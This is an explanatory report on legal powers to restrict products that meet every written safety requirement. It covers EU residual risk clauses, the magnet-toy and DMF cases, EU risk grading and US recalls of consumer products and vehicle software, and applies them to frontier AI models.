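# Restricting products that meet every written requirement: residual risk clauses and frontier AI models

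## What a residual risk clause is and why safety laws contain one

A residual risk clause is a legal provision that lets a public authority act against a product that is dangerous even though it meets every written requirement. Safety laws for toys, machines, cars, medicines and aircraft contain such clauses, usually under no particular name. Under most product safety law, legislators and engineers set rules in advance, companies build to them, and a product that passes may go on sale. The clause covers dangers that those rules omit. Depending on the law, the authority may be a medicines agency, the European Commission or a market surveillance authority, which is a national office that checks goods already on sale. The provider is the company that makes the product and is legally responsible for it, though product laws mostly use the older word "manufacturer".

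Magnetic toys are one example. By the mid-2000s, the magnets in children's building sets and other toys had become much stronger and came loose more easily. Children swallowed them, and two or more swallowed magnets attract each other and can perforate or block the intestine. A 20-month-old boy died after nine magnets from a sibling's building set bound together in his gut, as HealthDay reported in *Magnetic Toys Pose Risk of Severe Bowel Injury*. The US CDC's *Gastrointestinal Injuries from Magnet Ingestion in Children* (2006) listed one death and 19 other cases that needed surgery since 2003.

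Toy companies recalled more than 18 million magnetic toys worldwide in the summer of 2007. Europe's detailed toy safety standard at the time, EN 71-1, contained no technical requirements for magnets, as the European Commission acknowledged in its *Commission Decision of 21 April 2008*. A toy could therefore pass every test in the standard and still shed magnets that could kill a child.

### How written requirements come about

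A written requirement is a specific rule or technical standard, fixed in advance, that someone can check a product against. EU product law keeps most of the technical detail out of the statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) is a template with model provisions that legislators apply to each product law, as the Parliament's research service explains (EPRS, 2026). Under this template, legislators state "essential requirements" as results. For example, a toy must not endanger a child who plays with it in a foreseeable way. Standards then put those results into technical terms.

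The missing rules on magnets came about in the usual way, through a request from the European Commission to CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, in May 2007. In its *Standardisation Mandate to CEN to Draw Up a Standard for Magnetic Toys* (2007), the Commission asked for construction rules that would keep children under 14 from swallowing hazardous magnets, with a possible exemption for certain educational sets that carried warnings. It also asked for an annex relating the standard's clauses to the essential requirements, so that users could see the extent of the standard's legal effect. The Commission gave CEN 24 months and left the engineering to it.

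The British government's *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025) defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that companies can use to show compliance once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. A product built to a recognised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means it is treated as satisfying the law unless someone shows otherwise. For example, a toy maker who follows EN 71-1 does not have to persuade every national authority that a given edge is blunt enough, because the authorities start by assuming it is. Companies may also prove conformity by other means, but then they have to make the case themselves.

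The presumption applies only to risks that the standard covers. EN 71-1 had no magnet rules, so following it never created a presumption that a toy's magnets were safe. Evidence can also overcome a presumption. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023) governs the safety of consumer products where no more specific EU law covers the risk. Under Article 7(3), authorities may take all appropriate measures if there is evidence that a product is dangerous despite the presumption.

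The toy law of 2007 required manufacturers to submit a toy to an independent body for examination if it posed a risk that the standard did not cover. This requirement helped only if the manufacturer had noticed the risk.

### Why the list is never complete

A longer list would not have solved the problem permanently. Magnets had long been in toys, and the standard's drafters had little reason to single them out. The standard stayed the same when the product later changed. EU law already dealt with small parts in toys for small children, but it did not properly cover magnets in toys for children over three, and some of the children who swallowed magnets were as old as 12.

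Writing the new rule also took time, and the injuries continued while it was being written. In *Small Magnets Are Injuring Children*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reported that children were still going to emergency rooms after five recalls covering more than eight million products.

A single broad rule that products must be safe would give manufacturers no way of knowing beforehand what to build, and inspectors nothing quick to check. So legislators tend to pair a detailed list with a broad power held in reserve. A regulator is a natural holder of that power because it can open a case itself as soon as reports of harm come in. Legislatures write their rules before the harm occurs, and courts rule afterward and only if somebody brings a case.

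### Three legal designs

The most direct design is an express power to act against products that meet every written requirement that applies to them. The model is Article R33 of the European Parliament and Council's 2008 Decision. If a member state finds that a product complies with the law but still "presents a risk to the health or safety of persons", it must require the company to remove the risk, withdraw the product from sale or recall it. R33 has no force until legislators copy it into a particular law, as they did for high-risk AI systems in Article 82 of the EU's AI Act. The template is due to be replaced by a European Product Act, with a proposal expected in the third quarter of 2026 (European Parliament, 2026).

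A general safety duty is another way for the law to cover the same product. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's 2023 Regulation reads in full: "Economic operators shall place or make available on the market only safe products." A safe product is one that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. Selling a dangerous product therefore breaches the regulation even if no rule mentions the danger. The Commission acted against magnetic toys under the regulation's predecessor, a 2001 directive. It used the same directive to ban consumer products containing dimethylfumarate, an anti-mould chemical that had injured users of furniture and shoes in five countries (European Commission, 2009).

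The remaining design is a licence. Nobody may sell a medicine or fly an airliner until an authority has approved it, and the authority can later suspend or withdraw its approval. Under Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code for medicines, national agencies must suspend, revoke or vary an authorisation if they judge that the medicine's risk-benefit balance is not favourable.

The express power and the general duty overlap more than their wording suggests. Essential requirements are so broad that an authority that finds a toy dangerous can often conclude that the toy breaches one of them and that the standard was deficient because it didn't cover the danger. The European Parliament and Council's 2008 Decision has a separate procedure for that finding, in which the Commission takes the deficient standard back to the body that wrote it. R33 covers the remaining dangers, which fall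 outside even the broad requirements.

### What the design changes: proof, fines and blame

Under R33, the authority first evaluates the product against all the requirements of the law in question. To restrict a product that complies, the authority must then show that it presents a risk anyway. What the company knew or should have done is irrelevant. Under a general safety duty, the authority has to show that the product is not "safe", which involves judging how much risk is acceptable. Under the 2023 Regulation, the existence of a less risky rival is not grounds for treating a product as dangerous. A licensing authority starts from an easier position, because the company had to prove its case to get the licence and the authority need only assess whether that case still holds.

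Authorities can normally fine a company only for breaking the law. When an authority issues an order under an express power, it has found that the company complied, so it can make the company pay for a recall but cannot punish it unless it disobeys the order. Under a general duty, the sale itself was unlawful, so the authority can impose a penalty even though no rule named the danger. Companies object to such penalties, arguing that they could not have known of the danger. Suspending a licence involves no fine, but it stops sales, which may cost the company more than a fine would.

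Compliance affects blame in a similar way. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's 2008 Decision note that manufacturers and importers who market non-compliant products are liable for damages under the EU's product liability directive. Injured people can therefore cite a finding of breach against a company, and the company can cite a finding of compliance in its defence, but neither finding settles public disputes over blame. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million Rock 'n Play infant sleepers in 2019, according to the CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock 'n Play Sleepers* (2023). Two years later, a spokesperson maintained that the sleeper "met or exceeded all applicable regulatory standards", Good Morning America reported. The chair of a congressional committee said that the company had ignored multiple warnings of injuries and deaths. By January 2023,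 more than 90 deaths had been associated with the product, according to the CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock 'n Play* (2023).

A provider will probably cooperate sooner with an order that doesn't include a finding that it broke the law. It may still fight either kind of order when millions of units are at stake.

### The steps an authority goes through

Whatever the design, using the power takes roughly the same steps, and the magnet case ran through most of them.

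1. The authority notices the danger. Member states told the Commission about American magnet accidents in 2006 and about incidents in Europe in 2007.

2. It finds a legal basis. The Commission judged the procedures under specific EU laws, such as the toy directive, too slow. It turned to Article 13 of the 2001 directive, which allowed temporary EU-wide measures against a serious risk. Three conditions applied: member states had to differ significantly in their approach, other procedures had to be too slow for the urgency, and only action at EU level could deal with the risk effectively.

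3. It meets the evidence threshold, which is how strong the evidence of danger must be before the authority may act. For magnets the Commission relied on accident reports and on the recalls that companies had already launched.

4. It chooses a restriction. From 21 July 2008 magnetic toys had to carry a warning about swallowed magnets, and national authorities had to take unmarked ones off the market. The European Commission itself described this as "a partial, temporary, short-term solution". It left member states free to go further against any magnetic toy that proved dangerous, warning or no warning. A temporary restriction that an authority imposes before it has finished its full investigation is an interim measure.

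5. It hears the provider. Under R33 the Commission must consult the company, as well as the member states, when it evaluates a national measure.

6. The restriction survives review, or fails. Under R33 the Commission decides whether the national measure is justified. Courts may have their say as well.

7. The lesson becomes a written requirement. EN 71-1 now has a clause on magnets, number 4.23, and CASP (2022), an EU programme in which national authorities test products together, has since checked toys against the standard. An ordinary compliance test now catches a danger that once needed an emergency decision.

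The order is not strict. The Commission asked CEN for the permanent rule eleven months before it adopted the temporary one.

### Frontier models and emergent capabilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it on very large amounts of text and other data, and people use it for writing, programming, research and much else. An emergent capability is an ability that a model's developers did not aim for or predict. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, is a mild example. Nobody had trained it specifically to program, but OpenAI found that it could write simple programs from a description in English. Most such surprises are harmless or useful, but a safety authority would worry about others, such as an unexpected skill at breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon.

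A checklist is less likely to cover the dangers of frontier models than those of toys, because a standards committee can write a test only for a danger it can name. The magnets changed physically before they became a serious hazard, and anyone with the right instrument could have measured the change. But users may discover months after a model's release what it can do with a new tool or a cleverly worded instruction, even though the model itself has not changed. When the Commission acted on magnets, it could also cite several years of accidents and recalls in the millions. The first accident with a frontier model might be too large to wait for, so the authority would have to argue from test results about harm that has not happened yet.

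Consumer law partly addresses products that learn. Under Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's 2023 Regulation, a safety assessment must consider "the evolving, learning and predictive functionalities of the product" where the product's nature requires it. The article specifies what an authority should examine, but not how much evidence about an unforeseen ability would justify taking a product off the market.

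## Acting on a compliant consumer or industrial product in the European Union

When a European authority starts investigating a product, it usually doesn't know whether the product complies. EU law therefore has one starting procedure for all suspect products, and the next steps depend on what the authority finds. This structure comes from three model articles, R31, R32 and R33, in the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). The legislators made only a "clear political commitment" to copy these articles into later product laws, and they may depart from them if they give reasons. By 2022, 23 EU laws and one delegated act followed the template, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), though a law can follow it without including every article.

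### From a national finding to an EU decision

Suppose the Finnish authority hears that a certain electric heater has set curtains on fire. Under R31, the authority must evaluate the heater against every requirement of the relevant law once it has sufficient reason to believe that the heater presents a risk. The company must cooperate.

If the heater fails a requirement, the authority orders the company to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, within a period that fits the nature of the risk. If the problem seems to extend beyond Finland, it also tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and ordered. The company must then correct all the affected heaters it has sold anywhere in the EU.

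If the company ignores the order or does too little, the Finnish authority itself provisionally restricts the heater and informs the Commission and the other states without delay. Its notice must include the company's arguments and specify whether the heater failed the law's own safety requirements or the harmonised standard was deficient. Other states then report their own measures and any objections. If neither a state nor the Commission objects within the period set by the relevant product law, the Finnish measure counts as justified and every state must restrict the heater.

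R32 applies when somebody objects to the measure or the Commission thinks it conflicts with EU law. The Commission consults the states and the company, then decides whether the measure is justified. If it is, all member states must make sure the heater leaves their markets. If it isn't, Finland must lift the restriction. If the standard was at fault, the Commission also asks a committee for an opinion on the standard. Repairing a standard this way can be slow. EPRS considers it conceivable that the revised template will let the Commission issue its own technical rules, called "common specifications".

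If the heater meets every requirement but still sets curtains on fire, R33 requires Finland to act, and the company must again correct its products across the EU. The risk need not be serious. The nearest definition of risk is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or another protected interest more than is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. A heater therefore does not present a risk merely because it gets hot.

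From here the procedure differs from the one for non-compliant products in several ways:

- Finland must report every R33 measure immediately, even if the company obeys and has sold the heater only in Finland.

- The Commission must evaluate every measure and decide whether it is justified. No measure becomes justified through silence.

- The Commission addresses its decision to all member states and may "propose appropriate measures". But the European Parliament and Council left out of R33 the sentence in R32 that obliges all the other states to take the product off their markets. How far Sweden must follow Finland is therefore less clear.

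- R33 has no fallback for a company that refuses. The authority has to rely on its general enforcement powers, and the company has a right to be heard under Article 18 of the 2019 Regulation.

The 2019 Regulation widens the gap. Under Article 11(9), if one national authority decides that a product is non-compliant, authorities in all other states must presume the same unless one of them has investigated and concluded the opposite. A finding that a product is compliant but dangerous creates no such presumption. Authorities can still share their evidence, and a company's EU representative must tell them if it has reason to believe that a product presents a risk, whether or not there has been a breach. Even so, an authority has good reasons to call a heater non-compliant if it plausibly can.

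R33 requires the company to ensure that the product no longer presents the risk "when placed on the market". That wording suits products that change little afterwards, such as heaters, better than it suits software. In its 2022 evaluation, the European Commission set out to examine whether the framework works for products that change after sale, either through updates or because they contain a machine learning system that keeps learning.

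### How later laws changed the wording

Legislators have copied R33 fairly closely into several laws besides the AI Act. Article 21 of the Low Voltage Directive and Article 42 of the Radio Equipment Directive, both from 2014, are versions of it. The heater would come under the Low Voltage Directive.

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers products with digital elements such as software and connected devices, departs further from the model. The compliance firm Prighter's *Compliant products with digital elements which present a significant cybersecurity risk* reproduces the wording of the Act's Article 57. R33 requires only "a risk", but Article 57 requires the authority to find a significant cybersecurity risk and also a risk to one of several listed interests. This test is harder to meet because proof of a serious software flaw is not enough by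 itself.

In other respects Article 57 is wider. The interests it lists include health and safety, compliance with laws that protect fundamental rights, and the availability and confidentiality of certain services. The authority also looks at the manufacturer's processes, and may act even if both the product and the processes comply. It could therefore act against a company that handles reports of security flaws as the law prescribes but still leaves its customers exposed. Authorities cannot use the article until 11 December 2027, according to *Art. 57 CRA*, a guide to the act by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

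### When the general safety duty applies

Sofas, shoes and candles have no detailed EU safety law of their own, so they fall under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation. The regulation also applies to products that have their own safety law, but only for risks that law does not cover. An authority dealing with a dangerous toy must therefore first check whether toy law covers that kind of danger, because this determines which power it can use.

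Under the General Product Safety Regulation, the presumption of conformity also applies to a product that meets national safety law if no relevant European standard exists. Article 7(3) covers products that are dangerous despite this presumption.

A highchair can meet every stability clause in its standard and still tip over when a child leans sideways. To act, the authority needs evidence that the chair is dangerous, but the article doesn't require a serious risk, a minimum number of accidents or scientific proof.

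If no presumption applies, the authority has more discretion in judging safety. Article 8 lists what the authority should consider, where available, including other standards, industry codes, the opinions of expert committees and what consumers can reasonably expect. The regulation also requires everyone who applies it to take account of the precautionary principle.

Legislators kept Article 7(3) when they relaxed other rules in 2024. They added emergency provisions for crises in which manufacturers cannot easily use the normal European standards. During such a crisis, goods that the EU has designated as crisis-relevant can be presumed safe if they meet other standards, and Article 7(3) applies to that presumption too.

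### Burns from sofas and shoes

The case of dimethylfumarate (DMF), an anti-mould chemical, shows how the general duty can work when a danger is unexpected. DMF in ordinary imported goods such as couches and shoes caused itching, redness and burns in hundreds of EU consumers, and in some cases acute breathing difficulties. The European Commission (2009) reported in a press release that one case involved a soft toy for small children. According to the testing company Intertek's *EU Dimethyl Fumarate (DMF) Ban Becomes Permanent*, DMF can pass through clothing to the skin, and people who become allergic to it stay allergic.

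Doctors can't tell from a rash alone what caused it, and a sofa contains dyes, glues and many other substances that might irritate skin. They usually trace contact allergies with patch tests, taping small amounts of the suspect substances to a patient's skin and checking for a reaction over the following days. If the patient reacts to a chemical, a laboratory can then look for it in the sofa.

EU rules on biocides, the chemicals that kill mould and other organisms, already kept companies from treating goods with DMF inside the EU. However, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 412/2012* (2012) explains that those rules did not restrict imports of goods treated elsewhere. A company could therefore import a sofa treated with DMF outside the EU without breaking the biocide rules, though it still had a duty to sell only safe products.

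Belgium, Spain and France imposed national restrictions first, according to Intertek. The Commission then used its emergency power under Article 13 of the 2001 directive, as it had for magnets. Its *Commission Decision of 17 March 2009* (2009) classed DMF as a serious risk and described the skin inflammation as particularly difficult to treat. From 1 May 2009, member states had to keep products containing DMF off the market, and companies had to withdraw and recall those already sold.

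The ban set a limit of 0.1 milligrams of DMF per kilogram, which applied to each component of a product, according to the testing company Bureau Veritas. Suppose a 50-kilogram sofa contains 2 milligrams of DMF, all of it in a 5-kilogram leather cover. The average over the whole sofa is 0.04 milligrams per kilogram, which is under the limit. But the cover, which people touch, contains 0.4 milligrams per kilogram, or four times the limit, so the sofa fails.

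The emergency ban was temporary, and the European Commission extended it by amending the decision in March 2010, March 2011 and January 2012. In May 2012, just over three years after the ban began, the Commission replaced it with a permanent rule that put the same limit into REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. The permanent rule closed the import gap by covering any article or part of an article on the EU market, wherever the manufacturer had treated it.

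The Commission had settled for a warning label on magnets. Laboratories could test for the amount of DMF in a product, so the emergency measure on DMF already worked much like a written requirement. An inspector could test a shoe without waiting to learn whether it had hurt anyone. A similar limit on a frontier model would need a measurable property that rises and falls with the danger, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

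### How authorities grade the risk

An authority that found such a sofa for the first time today would have to grade the risk. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out the method. It covers both general consumer products and products under specific laws, so authorities use it for cases under Article 7(3) and under the provisions copied from R33.

The authority begins with a harm scenario, which is the sequence of events from the product's hazard to the injury. The scenario starts with an intended user using the product in a foreseeable way. It has three to five steps and should follow the shortest path to harm, because each extra step lowers the calculated probability.

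Next, the authority rates the injury on a scale of four:

1. Minor: first aid is enough, and the person usually recovers completely.

2. Moderate: the person may need to visit a hospital, and any limits on functioning last no more than six months.

3. Severe: the person normally needs a hospital stay and either has trouble functioning for more than six months or permanently loses some function.

4. Life-threatening: the injury could kill, cause serious disability or affect reproduction.

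The authority then estimates the probability of each step over the product's lifetime, multiplies the estimates and reads the result off a grid:

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
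| Over 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose a sofa contains an irritant that no rule mentions. The authority estimates a 1 in 2 chance that the chemical reaches a sitter's skin, a 1 in 100 chance that the sitter then becomes allergic, and a 1 in 10 chance that the allergy puts the person in hospital and limits them for more than six months. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 2,000. The injury is level 3, and at that probability the risk is high.

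The authority should also consider the milder outcome. If the other nine in ten allergic people get a level 2 rash, the probability is ½ × 1/100 × 9/10, or about 1 in 222, which is again "high" on the grid. When scenarios produce different grades, the authority uses the highest.

If better data showed that 3 in 100 exposed people become allergic, instead of 1 in 100, the probability of the severe scenario would rise to about 1 in 667 and that of the milder one to about 1 in 74. Both risks would then count as serious. A member state must report measures against serious risks through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, but reporting is optional for lesser risks. In this example, a change in one rough estimate decides whether the other countries are sure to get a warning. Countries that get one must report back on whether they found the sofa and, if they took no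 action, explain why.

Authorities may presume a serious risk without calculating it if, for example, the company has already recalled the product voluntarily or the product contains a chemical above a limit in the EU's harmonised product laws. DMF is now subject to such a limit, so an inspector who finds too much of it in a shoe doesn't need to identify an injured customer or construct a harm scenario.

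The grid works poorly for products that sell in very large numbers, because it measures the risk from a single unit. A 1 in 2,000,000 chance of death counts as low, yet the expected toll from 10 million units is about five deaths. With an AI model it is hard to say what the unit is, since a single model may serve millions of people. The method also starts from a hazard that someone can describe. While the cause of the sofa burns was unknown, an authority could have counted the injuries but would have struggled to describe the steps that led to them.

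### How often authorities use the route for compliant products

Public figures on the use of R33 are hard to find. The European Commission focused its 2022 evaluation on other matters, such as how well product laws match the template and how testing bodies work. It left out the general market surveillance rules of 2008, which it had already reviewed separately. Safety Gate is not much help for counting cases either, because under the 2024 method the Commission classifies notifications by level of risk and type of notice, not by whether the product complied.

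The Commission should be able to count the R33 cases, since member states must report each one to it and it must rule on each. There are probably few, because authorities can often find a breach instead. An authority that wanted to use the AI Act's version of R33 would probably have few published decisions to guide it.

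## Recalling compliant products and vehicles in the United States

American regulators usually act against a dangerous but compliant product by looking for a defect. A product can be defective without breaking any standard, so the regulator doesn't have to accuse the company of a breach or show that a standard was deficient. In that respect the approach resembles R33. Regulators can use the defect-based approach for consumer products under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, which the CPSC enforces, and for vehicles under a 1966 law, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces. The test for a defect differs between the two laws.

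### What counts as a substantial product hazard

The CPSC can order a recall if a product presents a "substantial product hazard". Under section 15 of the 1972 act, such a hazard can be a breach of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, or a defect that creates such a risk because of its pattern, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk, or some other reason. For a compliant product, the CPSC therefore has to decide whether there is a defect and whether it creates a substantial risk.

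The CPSC interprets the section, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), to mean that a product can be defective even if the factory made it exactly as designed. One example is a kite made of electrically conductive material, which could electrocute someone if it caught on a power line. The material makes the kite prettier, but it is still a design defect. A knife isn't defective for being sharp, because a blunt knife is useless. In less clear cases, the CPSC weighs the product's usefulness against factors such as who is exposed to the danger, how obvious the danger is and whether the maker could have foreseen misuse.

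The CPSC doesn't need to know what causes a defect. Suppose a company advertises a garage fan that switches on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but the fan stays off. It is defective even if nobody can explain the failure, because people rely on it to clear the fumes.

Any one of the factors in section 15 can make the risk substantial. Even a single defective unit can be enough if the injury would be serious or is likely. The test has no numerical thresholds like those in the EU's risk grid, so it is harder for companies to predict which risks will count as substantial. But it takes account of total sales, which the EU's grid leaves out.

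Compliance can count in a company's favor when CPSC staff decide whether to seek corrective action and what kind, but it does not excuse the company from reporting a defect. A company must tell the CPSC immediately once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The CPSC expects companies not to wait for an injury before reporting, and a company may deny in its report that the product is dangerous.

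### Orders and emergencies

If a company refuses to recall a product, the CPSC must offer a formal hearing before it can order the company to act. It can then make the company stop sales, warn the public, and repair the product, replace it or refund the price. Companies could choose between repair, replacement and refund until 2008, when Congress gave that choice to the CPSC. The agency doesn't have to compare the costs and benefits of a recall before ordering one. A few companies have fought the CPSC at this stage, including sellers of small magnets and of an infant lounger, but most agree to a recall before a hearing.

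The product may stay on sale during the hearing process. The CPSC can ask a federal court to halt distribution until the proceeding ends, but each injunction lasts at most 30 days unless the agency obtains an extension.

Section 12 of the act separately lets the CPSC sue over "imminently hazardous" products, which the U.S. Code defines as those that present an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The CPSC can sue even if a safety rule already covers the product. A judge can order a recall or refunds, or have the goods seized. Once it has filed the case, the CPSC can order the company to stop distribution and warn the public without holding a hearing, but it must withdraw the order if the judge finds no imminent hazard. Where appropriate, the CPSC must also start work on a safety rule for the product.

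### What the CPSC may tell the public

A regulator that can't yet order a recall can still warn people, but section 6(b) of the act (*Public disclosure of information* in the U.S. Code) limits the CPSC's freedom to do so. Before publishing information that identifies a manufacturer, the agency must normally give the company 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair. If the company disputes the accuracy and the CPSC still wants to publish, it must normally give at least five more days' notice. The company can use that time to ask a court to block publication, though manufacturers very rarely do, according to a guide on the law firm Mintz's website (2020).

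The defect reports that companies must submit have stronger protection against disclosure. The CPSC can't release them unless it has issued a formal complaint, reached a written settlement, obtained the company's consent or published a finding that public health and safety requires quicker disclosure.

These limits do not apply if the CPSC has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a safety rule or the act. A company whose product meets every rule therefore gets more protection from bad publicity than one whose product fails a test. There is a case for this, since a mistaken warning could ruin a sound product, and the retraction that the law requires might not repair the damage. But it may also delay public warnings about dangers that the rules missed.

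### The Peloton Tread+

Peloton sold the Tread+, a home treadmill, from September 2018 to April 2021 for about $4,295. Its moving belt could pull children, pets and objects under the rear of the machine, and a six-year-old died this way.

The CPSC urged Peloton to recall the treadmill, according to Consumer Reports' *Urgent Safety Warning Issued for Peloton Tread+ Treadmill*. Peloton did not, so on 17 April 2021 the CPSC used the health and safety exception to publish a warning. The agency knew of 39 incidents, including the death, and told families with small children or pets to stop using the machine immediately. CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021) includes both the warning and the later recall notice.

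Section 6(b) also required the agency to include Peloton's response. The company called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said that the Tread+ met the applicable safety standards and that owners had already been told to keep children away. The CPSC answered that at least one incident seemed to have happened while a parent was running on the treadmill, so locking the machine between workouts would not have prevented it.

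On 5 May, 18 days after the warning, Peloton agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills. By then the company had received 72 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the machine, including 29 of injuries to children, such as broken bones and severe abrasions. Owners could return the treadmill for a full refund until November 2022. Those who kept it could have Peloton move it to a room that children couldn't enter, and would get a software update that locked the machine after each use and required a passcode to unlock it. The lock would keep a child from starting the treadmill but would not protect one who came up behind a running parent. The CPSC said when it announced the recall that Peloton had also stopped selling the machine and was still working on changes to the hardware.

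The EU's risk grid gives a milder result for these figures than the CPSC's warning might suggest. Twenty-nine injured children among 125,000 machines is about 1 in 4,300, and one death is 1 in 125,000. If most of the injuries were moderate, the grid would rate both as "medium". That rating is a rough minimum, because people don't report every accident and the machines would have stayed in use for years. Under the American test, the CPSC could give more weight to the severity of the injuries and the age of the victims.

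The CPSC never had to prove the treadmill was defective. The warning probably did more than the threat of a hearing to change Peloton's mind, because few parents would buy a machine that a federal agency had just told them to stop using.

### When a vehicle has a defect

The 1966 vehicle law treats a breach of a federal safety standard and "a defect which relates to motor vehicle safety" as separate grounds for action. A manufacturer that discovers such a defect must notify the owners and, since 1974, has generally also had to fix it for free. A 1973 Senate report found that about 75% of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid for the repair, compared with 7.6% in one case where General Motors (GM) refused to pay.

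NHTSA can investigate and order a notification itself, after hearing the company's side. If the company still refuses, the government has to sue, and the court examines the evidence afresh. The most important of these lawsuits concerned the wheels of GM pickup trucks.

GM had put about 810,000 of the three-piece wheels on some 200,000 trucks from the model years 1960 to 1965. Some of the wheels failed suddenly on the road. GM said owners had overloaded their trucks, often with large campers. The government said the cause didn't matter, and a district court agreed that a large number of failures was enough to establish a defect.

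The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, rejected both positions. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Leventhal (1975) wrote for the court that a vehicle or part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as overloading a truck. It excludes ordinary ageing and wear, so eventually burning out doesn't make a light bulb defective.

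The court defined a "significant" number of failures as more than a trivial number. The threshold depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safe driving. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners describing 436 wheel failures, and a statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 by contacting every owner it knew of. Even 1,503 failures would be less than 0.2% of the wheels.

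The ruling also held that if a part is supposed to last as long as the vehicle, the government only has to show a significant number of failures, without explaining them. The manufacturer then has to prove that owners abused the vehicle in ways it couldn't have foreseen. GM got the chance to prove this because some of the government's own witnesses had described very heavy loads. But a plate on every truck weakened its case by giving a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels could safely weigh only 5,500 to 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres.

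### When the risk is unreasonable

A defect relates to safety only if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. GM didn't dispute this for the wheels, so the court didn't need to say much about it. The question came up two years later in a case about carburettors on 1965 and 1966 Chevrolets and Buicks. A metal plug could come loose and spill petrol into the engine compartment, and GM had records of at least 665 fires.

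GM admitted the defect but argued that the remaining risk was tiny. Most of the cars were off the road by then, and GM predicted no more than three further injuries. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Wright, 1977), holding that an engine fire is so dangerous that the risk was unreasonable as long as some fires were certain to happen. The court reasoned that the law was meant to prevent serious injuries, and that a company shouldn't escape its duty by delaying until most of the damage was done.

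NHTSA had considered acting about seven years before the ruling. It held back largely because GM wrongly predicted that failures would fall sharply, and it did not issue the order until 1974. Relying on a company's forecasts can delay a regulator by years.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated the test in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a case about the brakes of GM's X-cars. The number of failures again had to be more than trivial but did not have to be a substantial percentage of the total.

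### Recalls of driving software

Federal vehicle standards developed around parts such as brakes and lights, and did not prescribe how driving software should keep a driver attentive or interpret a row of traffic cones. The defect test still applies to such behaviour because it depends on how the vehicle performs.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million American cars over Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA had investigated a series of crashes and was concerned that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Inattention is a very foreseeable misuse when a car mostly drives itself, even if Tesla could point to its instructions to pay attention, much as GM had pointed to its load limits. Tesla sent the cars a software update over the internet that added more alerts and checks. After more crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened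 an inquiry the following spring into whether the update had worked.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Traffic law forbids this, but it governs how cars are driven, not how they are built. Waymo reported no collisions and said it had finished installing the corrective software by 17 November, before the recall.

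NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The agency said that most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, which is strong evidence that the problem persisted. It doesn't prove that the cars got worse, since the count after the fix covers almost a year and people may have been watching more closely.

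In a similar case, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed areas. NHTSA said every recalled vehicle had the flaw.

In November Waymo filed two more recalls, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of vehicles at 4,488, though another news report gave 3,871. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that the freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries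 from them, and was keeping its cars off freeways until it had a remedy. A second freeway recall within five months suggests that the June recall had not solved the problem.

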